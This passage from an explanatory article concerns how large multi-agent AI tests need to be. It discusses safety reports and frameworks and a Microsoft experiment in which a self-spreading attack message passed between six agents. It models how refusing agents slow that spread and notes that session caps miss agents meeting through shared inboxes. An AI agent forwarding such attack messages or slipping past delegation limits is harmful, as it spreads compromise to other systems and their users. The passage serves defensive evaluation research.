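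Commercial secrecy could also be an obstacle. Agents from competing companies will meet in deployment, so the companies may need to test them together. Hammond and colleagues think secrecy could prevent this, and that government safety institutes could help arrange joint tests. A 2026 memo from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, introduced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, still lists better evaluation methods among the basic challenges.

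Flint and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, warned about the complexity of multi-agent systems. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, the latest edition makes no specific policy recommendations, so it sets no required test size.

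*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by Casper, Mindermann and Galeev with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on agents that includes a principle called multi-agent stability. Under this principle, organisations that deploy agents should test for behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own safety tests. The contributors also want tests across separate deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, since these could fail together.

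Neither this principle nor Hammond and colleagues' proposals for evaluation and simulation specify how many agents to test. That is defensible, because no single size is large enough for every model and task. But both could recommend that testers report the population sizes they used and the largest population they expect in deployment, so that readers can at least see how far the results must be extrapolated.

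Australia's Gradient Institute recommends increasing realism in stages, from controlled simulations to monitored pilot programmes, according to the Australian department. Its *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* concerns systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. That organisation knows how many agents it has, which models they use and who can contact whom, so it is well placed to check whether the conditions for a calculation hold. Nobody has that information for an open network like Moltbook.

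Microsoft's test is a rare case in which a large company stated the population size. The platform had more than 100 agents, but the experiment with the self-spreading message used only six. It showed that the message could spread, but six agents were too few to show how far it would go.

A small fraction of agents on the platform adopted habits that limited the spread of attacks. If 5% of agents refused to forward an attack message, a random group of six would contain no refuser about 74% of the time, and the message would then seem unstoppable. In a large network where each agent forwarded the message to one other, it would reach a refuser after about 20 steps on average. If each agent instead forwarded it to several others, a few refusers would hardly slow it down. Hammond and colleagues cite simulations by Gu and others with up to a million agents, in which the number of steps needed to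 reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching 1,000 takes about ten steps and reaching a million takes about twenty.

Developers can also limit N directly. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic's framework for managed agents sets hard limits on how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate tasks to one another. Testers can then run the largest group the system allows, which removes much of the need to extrapolate. But the session limit does not cover agents in separate sessions that meet through a shared website or inbox, and that population may be far larger than any one session's.
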